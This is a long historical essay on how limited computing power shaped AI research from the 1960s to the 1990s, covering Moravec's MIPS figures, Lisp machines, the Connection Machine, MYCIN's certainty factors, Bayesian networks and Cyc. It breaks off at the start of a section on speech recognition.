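# How hardware limits shaped AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and whether they still do

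## The computers AI researchers had, and how they could distort research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make computers do things that people do by thinking or perceiving, such as diagnosing an illness or understanding speech. From about 1960 to 1990, most AI programs ran on computers that executed roughly a million instructions per second. A present-day phone executes tens of thousands of times as many. Researchers picked problems that these small machines could handle, trimmed their programs to fit, and gave up on some methods that needed too much arithmetic or memory. Several of those methods work well today. How much hardware affected which ideas looked promising, and how quickly researchers changed their minds when it improved, varied across the field.

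### Units of computing

The usual measure of speed in this period was MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Engineers commonly treated the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), as a 1-MIPS machine and rated others against it.

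AI researchers now measure computation in FLOP instead. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Researchers give the computation used to train a model in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. There is no fixed rate for converting MIPS to FLOP per second, because a cheap computer of 1985 could need dozens of instructions for one floating-point multiplication, while a single instruction on a current graphics chip performs many at once.

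Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. In 1965 he put the doubling time at a year, and in 1975 at about two years. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computation, which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked directly. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he estimated that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At those rates, computer power would have grown about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, which matches the figure he gives for general computer power over that period.

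### Thirty years at one MIPS

AI programs got almost none of that growth. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reviewed the machines used at the main AI laboratories and found that their speed stayed the same for decades while their price fell.

| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
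| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Supercomputers of 1990 did about a billion calculations per second, a thousand times what an AI researcher usually had. After 1990 the researcher's computing power doubled every year, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and a later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, extends the line to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. His *Power and Presence* gives lower figures for personal computers, 30 MIPS in 1995 and a little over 100 in 1997, so the higher series probably reflects expensive workstations. The change around 1990 is not in much doubt, though. A National Academies report that looked ahead to the computers of 1995 cited a rating of 20 VAX-equivalent MIPS for Intel's i486, a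 chip then selling for $950.

Moravec explains the flat period by two trends that cancelled each other out. For thirty years, the MIPS that a dollar could buy rose steeply, while the money spent on each program's computer fell about as fast. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American defence money bought very expensive machines for a handful of AI centres. Military support dropped sharply around the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then many more groups were sharing it. In the caption to his chart, *The big freeze* (1998), Moravec calls the result dilution, because there were more machines, each cheaper, but none much faster. The main exceptions were computer chess, which attracted sponsors, and a few fields such as oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where results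 were valuable enough to justify paying for the largest computers.

Some leading researchers also never asked for more computing power. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec considered this attitude a minor cause and lack of money the major one.

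Moravec compiled the record to support his larger thesis that computer power sets the pace of AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected to that thesis in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, complained that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and on the design of the machine. Moravec replied that the benchmark suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is precise enough to show speed differences of a hundred or a thousand times, but not to rank two workstations. Tests of the period put one Sun-3 model at about twice the speed of a VAX, for example, while Moravec lists both at about 1 MIPS.

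The flat line also hides an improvement. Dozens of people might share a PDP-10, whereas the owner of a Sun-3 had the whole machine. A single program's top speed stayed at 1 MIPS, but its usual speed on a weekday afternoon rose considerably.

### A laboratory in the 1980s

SUMEX-AIM, a Stanford computing centre that served medical AI projects around the United States over a network, described its machines in a progress report from about 1985. Until 1982 its main machine was a pair of DEC KI-10 processors. It then moved to a DEC 2060, which had two to three times the capacity. The 2060 was built around the KL-10, a processor type that Moravec rates at 1.5 million instructions per second. The machine had 96 terminal lines, so with every line busy, each user would have had about 16,000 instructions per second. Sharing worked only because most people at a terminal are reading or thinking most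 of the time.

Time-sharing worked badly for large programs in Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the problem in their 1977 *LISP Machine Progress Report*. A time-shared computer moves an idle user's program from memory to disk and brings it back when the user types something. Lisp programs had grown so big, and their users typed so often, that the computer spent much of its time moving programs back and forth. The PDP-10's Lisp systems also used 18-bit addresses, so a program could refer to only 262,144 words of memory, a little over a megabyte, and buying more memory could not raise that limit. The MIT group expected future programs to need five or ten times as much.

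AI researchers responded by building the Lisp machine, a computer for one person with a processor adapted to Lisp. Its 24-bit addresses could cover 16 million words, but the typical model held only 64,000 words in fast memory and kept the rest on disk, where access took about 25,000 times as long. In *The LISP Machine*, Greenblatt (1974) had promised a computer that ran at the "same speed at 3pm as 3am" for about $70,000, an estimate that had risen to $80,000 by 1977.

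MIT researchers founded a company, Symbolics, to sell the design. Its 3600 model ran at only about 5 million cycles per second but could complete many basic Lisp operations in one cycle, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Symbolics 3620*. The company's 1986 product sheet lists memories from 4 to 32 megabytes. In *Symbolics, Inc*, a student history of the company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, the Symbolics engineer David Moon recalled that the MIT AI laboratory's shared machine had 2 megabytes and cost about a million dollars. According to the same history, a Symbolics machine had little or no speed advantage outside Lisp, though it cost perhaps five times as much as a DEC computer. From the mid-1980s, cheap Sun and DEC workstations could run Lisp too, and the market for the specialized machines shrank.

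The biggest American customer for such equipment was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose Strategic Computing program was to spend a billion dollars over ten years on "machine intelligence", according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. In March 1984 the program's purchasing office bought thirty Symbolics 3600s for $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. The order is an example of Moravec's dilution, because the money bought separate machines for thirty researchers and left each researcher's programs running about as fast as before.

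Personal workstations were a reasonable choice. SUMEX-AIM's staff found that they made programming and graphical displays much better, and named processing speed and cost as the main drawbacks. The staff had bought five Xerox workstations in 1981 and could not equip most of their users. But the machines favoured research in which a person built a large, intricate program by hand and inspected it interactively. Someone who wanted to run a simple calculation over a great deal of data gained much less. Memory mattered as much as speed. A researcher could leave a slow program running for a week, but waiting would not make a large data set or a large table of numbers fit into a megabyte.

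### The Connection Machine

The Connection Machine seemed to offer AI researchers in the 1980s an escape from the limits of ordinary computers. Danny Hillis, a doctoral student at MIT, designed it by analogy with the brain, with up to 65,536 very simple processors that worked at once and passed messages through a network. His company, Thinking Machines, announced the first model, the CM-1, in 1986 and the CM-2 a year later. *Final Report*, an MIT student history of the company, gives their ratings as 1,000 and 2,500 MIPS. On paper, that was a thousand times the computing speed available to an ordinary AI program.

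A few AI laboratories received smaller CM-2s with 4,096 processors. Moravec tried one in 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, and described the attempt in his reply to Hanson. His robot program treated each sensor reading as a ray of evidence about what lay ahead and added the rays to a map made of grid cells. The CM-2 was good at problems where each processor handles one cell and exchanges data with its neighbours. Moravec's program had to realign two grids repeatedly, which meant sending data across the slow network. He wrote it in half a dozen ways and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work. A sixteenth of the full machine's rating would be about 156 MIPS, so roughly three-quarters of the nominal power was unused. The Sun workstation on his desk delivered 20 MIPS, and he concluded that two of those would have been cheaper and far more convenient.

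This is one man's recollection of one program, and the date of the comparison favors the desktop. In 1987, when a workstation ran at 1 or 2 MIPS, 40 would have been an enormous gain. Moravec answers that special-purpose machines generally needed about five years before their hardware and software worked well enough to use, and by then ordinary computers had caught up. He adds that other AI users had the same experience and that AI laboratories used their CM-2s very little. Thinking Machines also moved away from AI. Its first machine offered a version of Lisp as its only high-level language, but the CM-2 added Fortran, the language of physicists and engineers. Hillis said the CM-2's main customers were scientific users and oil companies.

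So even on a computer with a high MIPS rating, a method was practical only if the program suited the machine's layout, and someone had to spend months finding out whether it did. The computer scientist Sara Hooker later coined the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage this gives to ideas that happen to fit the available equipment.

### Three claims about hardware and judgement

People who say that hardware held AI back may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

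The simplest claim about hardware limits is that a method could not run usefully on the machines of its day. Arithmetic can often settle whether this is true. Moravec estimated that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match it. At 1 MIPS, one second of sight takes nearly 17 minutes to process. Anyone who called real-time vision of that quality infeasible in 1975 was right.

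A stronger claim is that researchers turned "this does not work on our computer" into "this does not work". Someone might train a tiny neural network, get poor results and conclude that such networks cannot learn anything hard. To prove that researchers made this error, a historian has to show what they wrote, since those who said only that the machines were too slow were right. The historian also has to show that the method works on a bigger computer without some other essential change. Moravec makes the accusation in passing when he writes of "seeds long ago alleged barren" that sprouted in the 1990s, but he does not name anyone who alleged this.

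Habits may also have outlasted the hardware limit. Moravec says that whole careers passed on 1-MIPS computers mainly from necessity, "but partly from habit" and from a lingering belief that the early machines ought to have been enough. One sign of this would be a gap between the year when a computer adequate for a method became affordable and the year when researchers tried the method on it. Such a gap is weak evidence alone, because researchers may have been waiting for data, software or a grant. What happened to Moravec's program suggests that the laboratories that left their Connection Machines idle had reasons other than conservatism. But someone who thinks, as McCarthy did, that present computers suffice has no reason to ask for a larger one, so the belief can help to keep the limit in place.

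Expert systems, speech recognition and translation, neural networks, chess and mobile robots are all useful test cases. The questions for each are what researchers judged infeasible and why, what it later took to make the thing work, and whether more computing would have been enough without new ideas. Data, theory or funding may also explain the outcome better than hardware does. A shortage of recordings, for example, could hold back a speech recogniser that learns from them. Wlodzislaw Duch stressed theory in the same commentary on Moravec's paper, calling speed only one necessary condition and pointing to unsolved problems such as how to represent complex knowledge.

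Funding is harder to separate from hardware as an explanation. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the growth of AI depended largely on public money, and that most of the federal share came from DARPA and other defence agencies. But in Moravec's account, programs were stuck at 1 MIPS because money was short, so the two explanations partly overlap. Funding is a separate explanation only where the missing money would have paid for people, data or years of work rather than computers.

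The best evidence of whether hardware held researchers back comes from running the old method on a new machine or the new method on an old one. If the old program succeeds on the new computer with nothing else changed, the old computer was the obstacle. If the new program could have run on the old computer, researchers lacked the idea.

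## Expert systems: uncertain reasoning and knowledge entered by hand

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as the choice of an antibiotic, by applying rules that its builders collected from human specialists. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose and treat meningitis and blood infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the retrospective *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case.

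Builders of expert systems in the 1980s often followed MYCIN in avoiding ordinary probability theory, which many AI researchers thought needed too much computation and far too many numbers. They also entered knowledge by hand, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out to enter all of common sense this way. Faster computers later did much to make entering common-sense knowledge by hand unnecessary, but probability became practical mainly through a better way of representing it.

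### How MYCIN combined uncertain evidence

The physicians who advised the MYCIN team used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they explained how a finding bears on a diagnosis. MYCIN's rules therefore had to express degrees of support, whereas the rules in DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, either applied or did not. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, the team first planned to use probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Most medical diagnosis programs of the time already worked that way.

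Those programs relied on a shortcut that critics called "idiot Bayes". As Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a survey from the early 1990s, their programmers assumed that each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, among people with the same disease, the findings occur independently of each other. These assumptions were often wrong, but they kept the number of required statistics small. Without them, a programmer would need separate statistics for every combination of findings. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, pointed out that a patient with fifty or sixty recorded findings probably has a combination that nobody has had before, so no hospital could collect the statistics.

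Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore invented the certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. The expert attaches one to each rule. When two rules with factors x and y bear on the same conclusion, the program combines them as follows:

- if both are positive, x + y − xy
- if both are negative, x + y + xy
- if they have opposite signs, (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

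When one rule's conclusion is another rule's evidence, the program multiplies the two factors, provided the first conclusion has gained support. Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a burglar alarm. Dr. Watson, a practical joker, calls Mr. Holmes to report hearing the alarm at Holmes's house, which supports "the alarm is sounding" with a factor of 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the same, with a factor of 0.9. Together, the reports give a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the reports support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

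The certainty factor of 0.94 measures a change in belief, not a 94% chance of burglary. Heckerman showed that a positive factor can be interpreted as (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. A factor of 0.94 then means that the evidence multiplies the odds by about 17. If a burglary happens on one day in 10,000, the two calls raise the chance to about 17 in 10,000.

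### Economies in the program, and why its errors did little harm

The MYCIN team took steps to save computer time. The program stored certainty factors as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 because decimal arithmetic took longer in Interlisp, the team's version of Lisp. It also ignored support of 0.2 or less, which kept it from pursuing weak lines of reasoning and asking the doctor extra questions.

Hardware limits also partly shaped the formula for opposite signs. MYCIN originally stored two totals for each conclusion, one for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could push the supporting total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then left only 0.199, which fell below the cut-off. Around 1977 Bill van Melle replaced this method with the formula above, which gives 0.995 in the same case. He wanted to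 stop one contrary rule from cancelling all the other evidence, and to save storage by keeping one number instead of two.

These savings were small and do not explain why the team avoided probability. Experts were the scarcer resource. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that set out five alternatives to the certainty-factor model and favoured one that also used the prior probability of each hypothesis. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more.

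In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. With the values 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1, MYCIN produced a different list of organisms in five cases but changed the treatment in only one. With just 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed the list in nine cases and the treatment in three. The chapter's explanation is that one drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and most conclusions depended on a single rule.

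So MYCIN's success was weak evidence that certainty factors were a sound way to reason, because the program worked in a field where its mistakes mattered little. Barclay Adams, at Massachusetts General Hospital, noted in 1976 that the model's limits could be serious in other fields. The MYCIN team agreed that they would have had reason for doubt if the program had had to name a single best diagnosis.

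### Evidence with more than one explanation

A small addition to the Holmes story makes the certainty factors give the wrong result. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and then hears a radio report of an earthquake. The report makes it more likely that the alarm is sounding. It should also make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. But a rule from alarm to burglary passes on any increase in belief, whatever caused it. With Heckerman's numbers, the certainty factor for burglary rises from 0.94 to about 0.99.

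Adding a rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary does not fix this, because the rule would lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even when nobody had called about the alarm, and in that case the earthquake has no bearing on burglary. The only accurate fix within the rule format is to write a separate rule for every combination of observations, which again requires the huge quantity of numbers that certainty factors were meant to avoid. A related error occurs when several pieces of evidence share a source. If radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster all come from one news agency, a system using certainty factors counts them as three independent confirmations.

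The inventors of certainty factors had not escaped the independence assumptions either. Heckerman proved in 1986 that the rule for combining two positive factors follows from Bayes' theorem if the evidence is independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, which is usually a stronger assumption than idiot Bayes makes. Shwe likewise describes MYCIN's rule as equivalent to a Bayesian model that assumes independent diseases and findings. Charniak had similarly written in 1983 that MYCIN and the diagnosis program Internist turned out to be "remarkably Bayesian after all". Shortliffe, one of the inventors, changed his mind and concluded with Heckerman, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that networks based on probability overcome many of the limits of certainty factors.

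### Bayesian networks

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues recall in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993) that AI researchers had considered probability "epistemologically inadequate and computationally infeasible". It seemed infeasible because someone would have to specify an enormous table of probabilities, and the computer would then have to calculate the chance of any event given any set of observations.

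For n yes-or-no variables, the table has 2^n entries, one for each combination. The entries must add up to 1, so the last follows from the others, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to supply. For 30 findings, that comes to 1,073,741,823 numbers. At four bytes each, they would fill about 4 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the memory of the largest Symbolics machine of 1986.

A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, replaces the table with a diagram. Each variable is a point, and arrows run to it from the variables that influence it directly. In Holmes's case, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from alarm to each neighbour's call, and from earthquake to the radio report. For each variable, the builder supplies a small table of its probabilities given each combination of its direct influences. If all the variables are yes-or-no and each has at most three direct influences,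 each table needs at most 2^3 = 8 numbers, so 30 variables need at most 240. Multiplying the matching entries from the small tables gives any entry of the big one.

| Problem | Numbers in the full table | Numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes's alarm, 6 variables | 63 | 12 |
| CHILD, 20 variables | about 1 billion | 230 |
| 30 yes-or-no findings, at most 3 direct influences each | 1,073,741,823 | at most 240 |
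| 60 yes-or-no findings, at most 3 direct influences each | about 10^18 | at most 480 |

Spiegelhalter and colleagues built the CHILD network with specialists at the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London. It was designed to diagnose newborn babies with heart disease from details that another hospital reports by telephone. Most of its variables have more than two possible values, so 20 of them are enough to produce a billion combinations.

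The saving comes from the arrows the builder leaves out. Each missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not directly influence another. Such claims can be wrong, but they are much easier to defend than the blanket independence assumption of idiot Bayes. In Charniak's medical example, lung symptoms tend to occur together in patients with hardened arteries, so they are not independent given that disease. A doctor would explain that the disease can weaken the left side of the heart, which makes blood back up into the lungs. Once the program has a variable for the heart condition, the lung symptoms can be independent given that condition, so one extra variable accounts for many correlations.

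### Computing with a network

A short list of numbers is no help if the computer has to expand it into the full table to answer a question. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to avoid this expansion in a series of papers that led to his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In his method, each variable keeps its own table and exchanges short messages with its neighbours. A message summarises what the evidence on one side of an arrow implies for the other side. If only one path connects any two variables, the method produces the exact probabilities. In such a network, with a processor for every variable, the time needed grows only with the length of the longest path.

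Many real networks have loops, however. A disease may cause two internal conditions that both contribute to one symptom. Evidence about the symptom then travels back to the disease by two routes, and simple message passing can count it twice. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, solved this by regrouping the variables:

1. Link any two variables that directly influence the same third variable, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
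2. Add further links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Collect the variables into groups, called cliques, in which each variable has a link to every other.
4. Arrange the cliques in a tree and pass messages between neighbouring cliques about the variables they share.

In the example with the loop, the disease and the two conditions form one clique, and the two conditions and the symptom form another. Each clique has a table of eight entries. The tree of cliques has no loops, so nothing gets counted twice. Jensen, Olesen and Andersen soon simplified the message passing, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter welcomed their version in the published discussion of the paper.

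Holmes's problem now comes out correctly. With the probabilities in Heckerman's article, the two phone calls raise the chance of a burglary from 1 to about 16 in 10,000, close to what the certainty factors implied. After the radio report, the chance that the alarm is sounding rises from about 17% to 73%. The chance of a burglary falls to about 6 in 10,000, even though nobody wrote a rule connecting earthquakes with burglaries.

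MUNIN, a Danish system for interpreting electrical recordings from muscles, was the network that motivated Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter. The paper *MUNIN* reports that exact inference was realistic in a network of non-trivial size. The network's version for a single muscle had 25 variables and, by the statistician Frank Critchley's count, 1,161 independent numbers. That is a lot to ask of an expert, but MYCIN's builders would have had to enter about as many if each of their roughly 500 rules had needed two or three.

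### What Cooper's proof left standing

In 1990 Gregory Cooper, who had helped test MYCIN's numbers eleven years earlier, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast method for a large family of hard problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Cooper's proof turns a logical formula into a network in which each input is a coin flip and a final variable is true only when the inputs satisfy the formula. The formula has a solution exactly when that variable's probability is above zero, so a fast way to check the probability would also be a fast way to check whether the formula has a solution.

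Networks with many intersecting loops are difficult because step 2 above produces large cliques. A clique of 30 yes-or-no variables needs a table of about a billion entries, which brings back the original problem. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that a related task, finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence, is also hard. It stays hard even when the amount of data needed to specify the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so a compact description does not guarantee a quick answer.

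But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so Cooper's theorem does not show that any particular medical network is slow to run, and networks with few loops remain easy. The theorem also applies only to exact answers. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician who opened the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, suggested approximating the answers by simulating the network many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard in the worst case too. Even so, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that there are probably models from which a computer can draw samples efficiently even though it cannot calculate the probabilities efficiently.

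### Faster machines or a better representation?

The strongest evidence that representation mattered is that the new method would have run on the old computers. A network of 30 variables in cliques of four has fewer than 500 table entries, and passing messages through it takes perhaps a few thousand additions and multiplications. Even at 50 instructions per operation, a 1-MIPS machine would finish in well under a second. With cliques of ten variables, it might need about 15 seconds, which a doctor could tolerate. The 240 numbers, or MUNIN's 1,161, would have fitted easily in a PDP-10's memory.

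The full table is still impractical on modern computers. A phone can now store a billion numbers, but an expert working around the clock would need about 2,000 years to supply them at one a minute, and estimating them from records would take far more than a billion patients. Faster computers also don't help much with large cliques, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the work. A machine 100,000 times as fast can handle a clique with only about 17 more variables.

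In the 1988 discussion, A. R. Thatcher proposed doing without the network. The program would instead search the clinic's records for past patients who matched the new one and report what proportion had the disease. This takes very little computing, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of records and findings. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter answered that it needs immense amounts of data even for problems of moderate size. The method was therefore limited by the number of patient records, which a faster computer could not increase.

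AI researchers could in principle have had the idea earlier. Heckerman traces the network representation to several independent inventors, including Sewall Wright in 1921 and I. J. Good in 1961. Spiegelhalter and colleagues add that geneticists studying inheritance in large families had published remarkably similar methods of calculation by 1978, and that nobody connected the two fields for another decade. The geneticists' methods were in print while MYCIN was still under development.

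Hardware did have a limited effect. Faster computers make simulation more useful, but only slowly, because each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also warned in 1993 that hospitals lacked the computing facilities to use a system like CHILD, however well it diagnosed. Neither point supports the older claim that probability was computationally infeasible. Using the full table was infeasible, but other ways of computing probabilities were feasible even on the computers of the time.

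Builders of Bayesian networks still had to collect knowledge from people. Critchley expected the networks that MUNIN's builders eventually had in mind to need 100,000 to a million numbers. Large sets of rules could also be hard to maintain. David Hand of the Open University told the same meeting about R1, a program that chose the components for DEC computer orders. It started with 450 rules and worked profitably with about 5,000, but at about 7,000, far fewer than Lenat proposed to write, it reportedly became impossible to maintain.

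### From AM and EURISKO to Cyc

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group that produced DENDRAL and MYCIN, taught that a program's competence comes much more from the knowledge people give it than from its method of reasoning. Expert systems seemed to prove him right, since a few hundred good rules and a simple inference engine could match specialists. If knowledge was the limit, faster computers mattered less. Robin Hanson later used a version of this view to argue against Moravec.

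Lenat came to the same belief through two programs that were meant to discover things for themselves. AM, his Stanford doctoral project of 1976, started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and a couple of hundred rules of thumb about what makes a concept interesting. By altering and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then its discoveries became dull. Lenat first blamed the fixed rules of thumb, which suited sets better than numbers, so he wrote EURISKO, which could also modify its own rules. With Lenat's help in sifting its ideas, EURISKO designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it too eventually stopped producing much of interest.

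In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation. AM represented a mathematical concept as a short Lisp program. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change to such a program often produces another meaningful concept, whereas in most subjects a small change to a description produces nonsense. AM relied on the knowledge implicit in its representation, and once it had used this up, further running produced little. On this account, a faster computer would only have brought AM to that point sooner.

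Researchers dispute how much AM and EURISKO achieved. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's published description of AM did not match what the program did. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, thinks the results may have been mildly exaggerated but still calls them unprecedented. He is puzzled that hardly anyone reused EURISKO's self-modifying rules, and that Lenat apparently did not use them in Cyc either. He guesses that the program was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon and that its code was not public. Researchers may also have abandoned an approach that was limited only by the small computers it ran on, but the programs' decline alone does not show this.

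Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, where his staff worked on Lisp machines. One of his two main reasons was that expert systems were brittle, because they had no general knowledge to use outside their narrow subject. His usual example was a skin-disease program that would diagnose measles if someone described a rusty car to it. The other reason was his belief that people learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program with very little knowledge can learn very little. Someone would have to type in the obvious facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that people stay dead after they die. Lenat hoped that in the mid-1990s the program would have enough of these facts to start learning the rest on its own by reading ordinary text.

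### Cyc's size and cost

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. His 1995 article *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* put the effort so far at about 100 person-years, which had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. If rules and statements are roughly comparable, his staff had written about four times as many as he had thought necessary, with less than a third of the labour. He had underestimated how fast people could enter knowledge, and greatly underestimated how much Cyc would need, since it still could not learn by reading on its own.

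The work continued at a company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until his death in 2023. By then Cyc held tens of millions of statements, and its staff had spent well over a thousand person-years on it. They wrote the statements in a formal logic and divided them into contexts so that, for example, vampires could exist in fiction but not in biology. Early versions attached numerical certainties to statements, but people could not assign the numbers consistently, so Lenat's team replaced them with statements that hold by default unless something contradicts them. MYCIN's staff had argued about the same difficulty in 1976, when Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a rule without upsetting the balance of the others.

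Cyc found some paying users, such as the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn researchers' questions into searches of patient records. But Cyc never became the general foundation that Lenat had intended for other AI programs.

### Language models and the case for explicit knowledge

Language models have since learned much of the common-sense knowledge that Lenat wanted to enter by hand. They are large neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone cannot determine it. By 2020 the best language models answered about 90% of these questions correctly. Current models discuss almost any everyday situation sensibly, without the stock of hand-entered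 facts that Lenat thought a program must have before it could learn from reading.

He was right that the programs of 1984 lacked knowledge, but wrong to treat this as an alternative to a shortage of computing. With enough computing, a program can extract knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, so the shortage of knowledge was largely a shortage of computing. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on some 300 billion word fragments. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 10 billion years to do this, even at one floating-point operation per instruction. The larger Connection Machine, at its full rating, would have needed about 4 million years.

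Cyc was still a defensible choice in 1984. No laboratory could have trained such a model then, and very little text was available in digital form. Someone who wanted a program with broad common sense within ten years had few options besides writing the knowledge down. The choice looks worse in hindsight because Lenat was planning a project that would last for decades, and over that time computing became vastly cheaper while typing stayed about as slow as ever.

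In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a defence of explicit knowledge, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argued that language models produce plausible statements that may be false, and that nobody can reliably trace where an answer came from. Cyc can display every step of an argument, and its staff can look up who entered the fact behind each step and correct any errors. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two, with a language model proposing statements and a system like Cyc checking them.

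The point about checking still holds, even with better language models. A hospital or a court may need to know why a program reached its conclusion as well as how often it is right. But a valid deduction is only as reliable as the facts it starts from, and a person can type a false statement into Cyc. In the most widely used kind of combination, a language model writes a computer program or a formal proof, and separate software runs or verifies it. This also makes little use of hand-entered common sense.

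Explicit knowledge also needed computing power. Lenat and Marcus concede that a general inference engine runs much too slowly when its logic can express anything people can say in English. Cyc's programmers got around this with more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules that each handle one kind of question quickly, and a general method for when none of them applies.

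## Speech recognition and machine translation: statistics against written rules

Speech recognition was the first large field of AI in which programs that estimated numbers from recordings and text overtook programs built from written expert knowledge. Machine translation later made the same change. The two approaches to speech recognition began competing in a research programme that DARPA funded from 1971 to 1976, when the field had a bad reputation. In a 1969 letter, John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, had compared people who worked on speech recognition to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He thought a general dictation machine was impossible unless it knew a language about as well as a native speaker does. According to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), the letter drove most American researchers to leave the field or work on very small problems.

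DARPA's programme was the big exception, because its planners did not limit their goals to what the machines of 1971 could do. Reddy lists these goals in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Within five years, a program should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The planners had in mind a computer of 100 MIPS, about a hundred times as fast as the ones in AI laboratories.

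### Hearsay-II and Harpy

The two best systems came from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and used computing time in opposite ways. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes both.

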